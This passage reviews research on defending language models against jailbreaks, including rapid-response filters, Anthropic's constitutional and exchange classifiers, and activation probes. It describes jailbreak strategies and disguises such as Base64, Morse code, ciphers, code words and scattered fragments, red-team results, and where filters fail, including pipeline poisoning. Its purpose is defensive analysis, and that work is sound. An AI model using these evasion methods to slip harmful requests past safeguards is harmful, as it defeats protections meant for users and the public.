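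They compared five ways of using the examples:

| Method | What the developer does with the examples | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a matching rule for each example, and any match blocks the prompt | strong on the observed kinds, much weaker on altered ones |
| Fine-tuning | trains Llama Guard 2 further on the examples and an equal number of harmless prompts | best on both |
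| Embedding | turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on the lists | much weaker on altered kinds |
| Similar examples | shows Llama Guard 2 the five most similar examples each time it judges a prompt | lost less on altered kinds than patterns or embedding |
| Added reminder | appends a sentence to the user's prompt that steers the model away from the jailbreak | sometimes did better on altered kinds than on observed ones |

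The first method works like the toy umbrella filter, except that a model writes the list of rules. Claude gets up to five tries to write each rule, which must match its example but none of a set of harmless prompts. The rules worked well against similar attacks, but an attacker can avoid them by changing the surface form of the text, as with the three Base64 strings for "umbrella".

Fine-tuning on just one example of each kind of attack cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for the kinds the researchers had observed and by 93.6% for altered versions.

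### How far the altered attacks had moved

The second figure depends on how different the altered attacks were. Peng and colleagues built them by changing each of the six kinds in one way:

| Kind of jailbreak | Observed form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR: a model keeps rewriting a request until it works | reworded requests | also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
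| ReNeLLM: the request sits inside a writing task | completing a table or a program | completing a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key: asks for a warning in place of a refusal | the basic request | adds an instruction about how the reply should begin |
| Many-shot: a long run of sample exchanges | a certain number of samples | more samples |
| Crescendo: approaches the subject over several messages | plain text | every message in Base64 or with digits for letters |
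| Cipher | Caesar cipher or character numbers | Morse code |

Three of these six changes are the kind a converter makes. All six keep the jailbreak's strategy, so the 93.6% measures protection against disguised versions of known jailbreaks, which is close to hybrid red-teaming, but not against new ways to persuade a model.

The cipher row may not show that the filter understood more, either. Llama Guard 2 probably can't read Morse code, since even the model behind its successor failed to decode most of the encodings in *Unread or Unenforced*. Fine-tuning on strings of numbers may have taught it to flag prompts made of odd symbols, which would catch Morse code without decoding it. That counts as a success in this test, but such a filter would also block harmless Morse code, such as a child's homework.

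### Number and quality of the examples

The number of generated examples mattered more than the model that wrote them. The average success rate of observed and altered attacks against the fine-tuned filter fell from 12% without generated examples to about 1.3% with 1,000 generation attempts per kind of attack. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating examples, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Over the same range, attack success rates roughly halved for the text-pattern and embedding defenses and hardly improved for the added reminder.

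Training on one repeated jailbreak already made attacks succeed much less often. If the observed and altered attacks started with similar success rates, the published reductions imply an initial rate of roughly 38%. Repetition alone would then have removed about two-thirds of the successes, and adding variety would have removed most of the rest.

The researchers also used models of 8 to 405 billion parameters to generate the variants. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily, and the choice of model made little difference to the other methods. They suggest that a stronger model can also be harder to prompt into writing jailbreaks, and that the variety of its output may matter more than its general ability.

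Many of the generated prompts were poor. One was supposed to hide a hacking request in character codes, but it decoded to a muddled question about securing access to a network. Another turned a request about a weapon into a question about building a community alarm from household items. Training a filter on such prompts as jailbreaks teaches it to block harmless text that has the form of an attack. Developers could catch this drift before training by decoding or back-translating each variant, as a tester would.

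Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts only slightly. After training, the researchers reset the filter's threshold so that the system refused the same share of its harmless training prompts as before. Both those prompts and the test prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, and the researchers note that the increase may be small partly because the filter got used to WildChat. Ordinary chat also contains little Morse code or Base64, so a filter that had learned to block every encoded message could still score almost perfectly on this test.

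*Rapid Poison* (2026) argues that because such a pipeline learns from what attackers send, they can slip in misleading examples that make the filter block harmless prompts or pass jailbreaks. Nobody appears to have published a reply, though Peng and colleagues had already written in 2024 that attackers who knew the procedure might find ways to exploit it, and had called for more research.

### Starting from written rules

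Jailbreak proliferation can't begin until someone has detected a jailbreak. Anthropic's pair of filters that preceded its exchange classifier needed only a description of the forbidden subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls that description a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that names harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as the chemistry of cooking.

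A model without refusal training writes prompts on each topic and replies to them, and another model discards any accidental refusals. For the umbrella example, the harmful list might cover folding, mending and buying umbrellas, and the harmless list might cover hats, raincoats and the weather. The harmless list helps the filters avoid blocking innocent users, and it also helps them catch jailbreaks. When the researchers left out the data generated from it, the filters became much worse at catching jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. Including it improved robustness by more than 40%.

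The next step, augmentation, expands the examples much as PyRIT expands seeds. The paper lists translation between languages, rewording by a model, changes to the standing instructions, known jailbreaks, and combinations of these. It doesn't specify which languages, encodings or jailbreaks were used, and the researchers say they left out some details to protect the system. The Decoder (2025) reported only that the examples came in "various languages and styles", so people outside Anthropic can't check whether they included Zulu or Morse code.

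The paper's test attacks included ciphers, translations, rewording by models, published jailbreaks such as many-shot, and attacks that Anthropic's own red-teamers had found. Some of the changes to the text also appeared in the training data, so the researchers set aside 5,681 attacks that used only strategies and changes absent from training, including some new jailbreaks and some designed to get past filters.

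One rule requires the input filter to block any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the message says. The filter must also flag any conversation it can't interpret. This lets it stop ciphers that are new to it and that it can't decode. The rule also covers harmless conversations, such as a puzzle fan explaining a cipher or a novelist teaching the model an invented language.

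As the model writes a reply, the output filter estimates at each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts off the reply when the estimate passes a threshold. A late cutoff is risky because the user keeps the text that has already appeared. When the researchers cut 10,000 replies to attacks at the point where the filter would have stopped them, 117 already contained harmful information.

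### What the red-teamers managed

Anthropic first had people try to get past a prototype of the two filters. Its main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that draws detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous subject, because someone without training would need help with many steps. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 of them actively tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to 15,000 dollars per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate, partly from self-reports, that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417.

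The participants knew how the system was built. After a first submission, they could learn which answers had reached half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards, then try once more. No report reached that level on all ten questions. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all reports.

Participants tried encodings, text hidden in images, role play and gradual escalation, but the most successful reports mostly used other methods. Some replaced the dangerous terms with vague ones, so that the reply was about a related harmless process. Others got very long replies that happened to mention enough of the checklist points. The researchers conclude that these participants beat the grading more often than they beat the filters.

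On a random tenth of the participants' prompts, a model with neither refusal training nor filters gave a successful answer about 16% of the time. The rate was low because many prompts no longer asked the original question. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, the input filter to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%.

These results need a serious qualification because the prototype refused about 44% of the messages on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A filter that blocks that many messages will stop many jailbreaks even if it has learned little about them. The researchers then built a usable version with more harmless examples, more kinds of augmentation and a smaller underlying model. Anthropic announced in February 2025 that this version was similarly robust, but it tested this with synthetic attacks, not human attackers.

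That version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, and the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The paper describes the test attacks as held out, but a summary of Anthropic's announcement says there were 10,000 test prompts, and only 5,681 contained nothing from training. If the larger number is right, some of the disguises had appeared in the filters' training data. The researchers also appear to have chosen the filters' thresholds using the same collection of attacks, which would make the result look a little better than it would on new ones.

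Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. The 339 active participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the system, according to the summary of the announcement. It withstood attacks for five days, then four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful techniques included ciphers and role play. Anthropic later said that a bug bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak, probably referring to this event, since the earlier programme had found none.

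### The price in harmless messages

The usable version refused an extra 0.38% of Claude.ai conversations, or 19 in the sample of 5,000, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Legitimate questions close to the forbidden subject were refused more often. Among 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked a further 3.4%. The false positive rate was 26% on chemistry questions from the graduate-level set GPQA, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, so the researchers think the errors come from a limited understanding of chemistry.

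A filter trained on variants can learn to block an encoding regardless of content if the developer encodes only the harmful examples. Suppose a filter should block questions about umbrellas and allow questions about hats. It trains on 100 of each in English, plus Base64 copies of the umbrella questions. It can label every encoded example correctly by blocking all Base64. Adding Base64 copies of the hat questions would remove that shortcut, because the filter would then have to decode the text to get the labels right. A filter too small to decode Base64 couldn't tell the two encoded sets apart, and would end up blocking both or passing both.

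Sharma and colleagues augmented both the harmful and the harmless examples for the prototype, while Peng and colleagues used harmless WildChat prompts unaltered. Anthropic's rule against teaching the model ciphers intentionally brings back the shortcut of treating an encoding as a sign of harm, because the filter should block the attempt even when the message itself is harmless. The published false positive rates cover ordinary traffic and chemistry questions, so it is unknown how often the filters block people who use encodings innocently.

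Badly made attacks also raised the number of false positives. Besides augmentation, Anthropic had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. Training on every attack that looked successful produced filters that refused too much, because many of the attacks had produced harmful replies that didn't answer the original question. The researchers kept only attacks whose replies overlapped with a model's direct answer, and balanced them with harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether a treaty bans chemical weapons. They still left this data out of the usable version, because the harmless questions were so similar to the forbidden ones that the filter had trouble telling them apart.

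### What the reply reveals

A filter on the reply can stop an encoded request without decoding it if the model answers in plain language. Whether it gets that chance depends on the disguise:

| What happens | Input filter gets | Output filter gets | Exchange classifier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in Base64, plain reply | `dW1icmVsbGE=` | "umbrella" | both |
| Question and reply in Base64 | `dW1icmVsbGE=` | `dW1icmVsbGE=` | both, still encoded |
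| User and model agree to call an umbrella "the cello" | the agreement | "the cello" | the agreement and "the cello" |
| Pieces of a question scattered through a long document | the pieces | the reassembled question or its answer | the pieces and what the model made of them |

Attacks that encode both the prompt and the response are hard to catch, because a filter that can't read the encoding gains nothing from checking both. The filter has to decode the text or treat the encoding itself as grounds for blocking. Encoding both also makes the model's answers worse, especially on long tasks.

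Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had beaten the earlier pair of filters by using code words and by scattering a request in pieces that each looked harmless. Their exchange classifier first judges the prompt alone, then rechecks the conversation as the reply grows, a batch of tokens at a time. It is the ordinary input filter, which had learned to block prompts containing ciphers, run on the whole exchange without special training. When a model puts scattered pieces back together, the result often looks enough like a cipher for the filter's training on ciphers to apply.

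Reading every reply with a larger filter took about 50% more compute than the old pair of filters. To reduce this, the team put a lighter classifier first, and later replaced that classifier with a probe, which reads activations that the protected model computes anyway. In the comparison of the four systems that follows, a serious hole is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions at half detail or better.

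| System | Serious holes found | Per 1,000 queries | Cost relative to the old pair | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Light classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

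The last row is the version for real use, and its single hole took 30 hours to find. One hole in 198,000 queries is weak evidence of an improvement on the other two newer systems, since even the old pair's rate would produce one hole or none in that many queries about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 holes in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests, so the table can't isolate the effect of reading the prompt with the reply.

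Red-teamers also needed more time to break the exchange classifier than the old pair. They found four jailbreaks against the old pair that answered all the questions at half detail, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No one in the paid programme found one against the final system. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using considerable effort and automated tools.

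Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But the team measured a rate of 0.073% for the old pair of classifiers, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic's claim that the new system adds roughly 1% to computing is better supported, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

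#### How the probe decides

The probe gives each token a score that rises with the evidence of harm. Training it is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose advice about umbrellas counts as harmful and advice about raincoats does not. Two replies both begin "To stay dry in the rain, plan ahead", then one recommends umbrellas and the other raincoats. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in the first reply and harmless in the second, pushing the probe towards 50% for an innocent sentence.

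Cunningham and colleagues give most weight in training to the tokens on which the probe is most confident of harm. The opening then counts for little, and the probe can rate it harmless in both replies. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. When the average passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system calls a larger classifier and combines the two scores:

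final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier did better combined than either did alone because they made different mistakes, even though both were trained on the same examples. Two classifiers of different sizes gave more similar outputs and gained less from being combined.

The probe may have an advantage on encoded prompts, though the team didn't test this separately. A model that can answer a question in a cipher must have worked out what the question means, and the probe reads the activations where that happens. For decoding, the probe therefore meets the condition of safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues set out in 2023. It could still fail in low-resource languages, where the signal for harm can be weak or missing. Probes also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

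### Disguises that nobody listed

Training on some variants helps against others. Sharma and colleagues trained versions of their filters on different numbers of augmentations, and those trained on more kinds generally caught more of the held-out attacks at the same false-positive rate. Larger input filters also lost less performance on unfamiliar disguises. Together with the 93.6% from Peng and colleagues, these results suggest that a filter learns something general from varied examples, especially if it is large enough to recognise what they have in common.

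The output filter did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, and the researchers offer two explanations. First, only the prompts were new, so a question in an unlisted cipher can still lead to an ordinary harmful answer like those the filter trained on. Second, the unfamiliar jailbreaks damaged the model's answers more, and poor answers looked more suspicious. The first explanation should hold for any model that answers in plain language. The second may matter less for newer Claude models, which lose much less of their ability under a jailbreak. However, competent harmful answers could also be easier to recognise, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

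The output filter loses its advantage when the reply is also in a cipher missing from its training data. Anthropic can now train its exchange classifier on the number-sequence cipher that often got past it, but an attacker can invent another cipher that the classifier hasn't been trained on.

Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend combining their filters with rapid response, and *Rapid Poison* lists Anthropic's safeguards among the systems that use it. Rapid response works only if the developer notices the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful reply after sending it, which is harder when the reply is in a cipher that the developer's tools can't read. If an attacker needs weeks of answers, retraining the filter within a day can stop most of the harm, but it comes too late if a single reply is enough.
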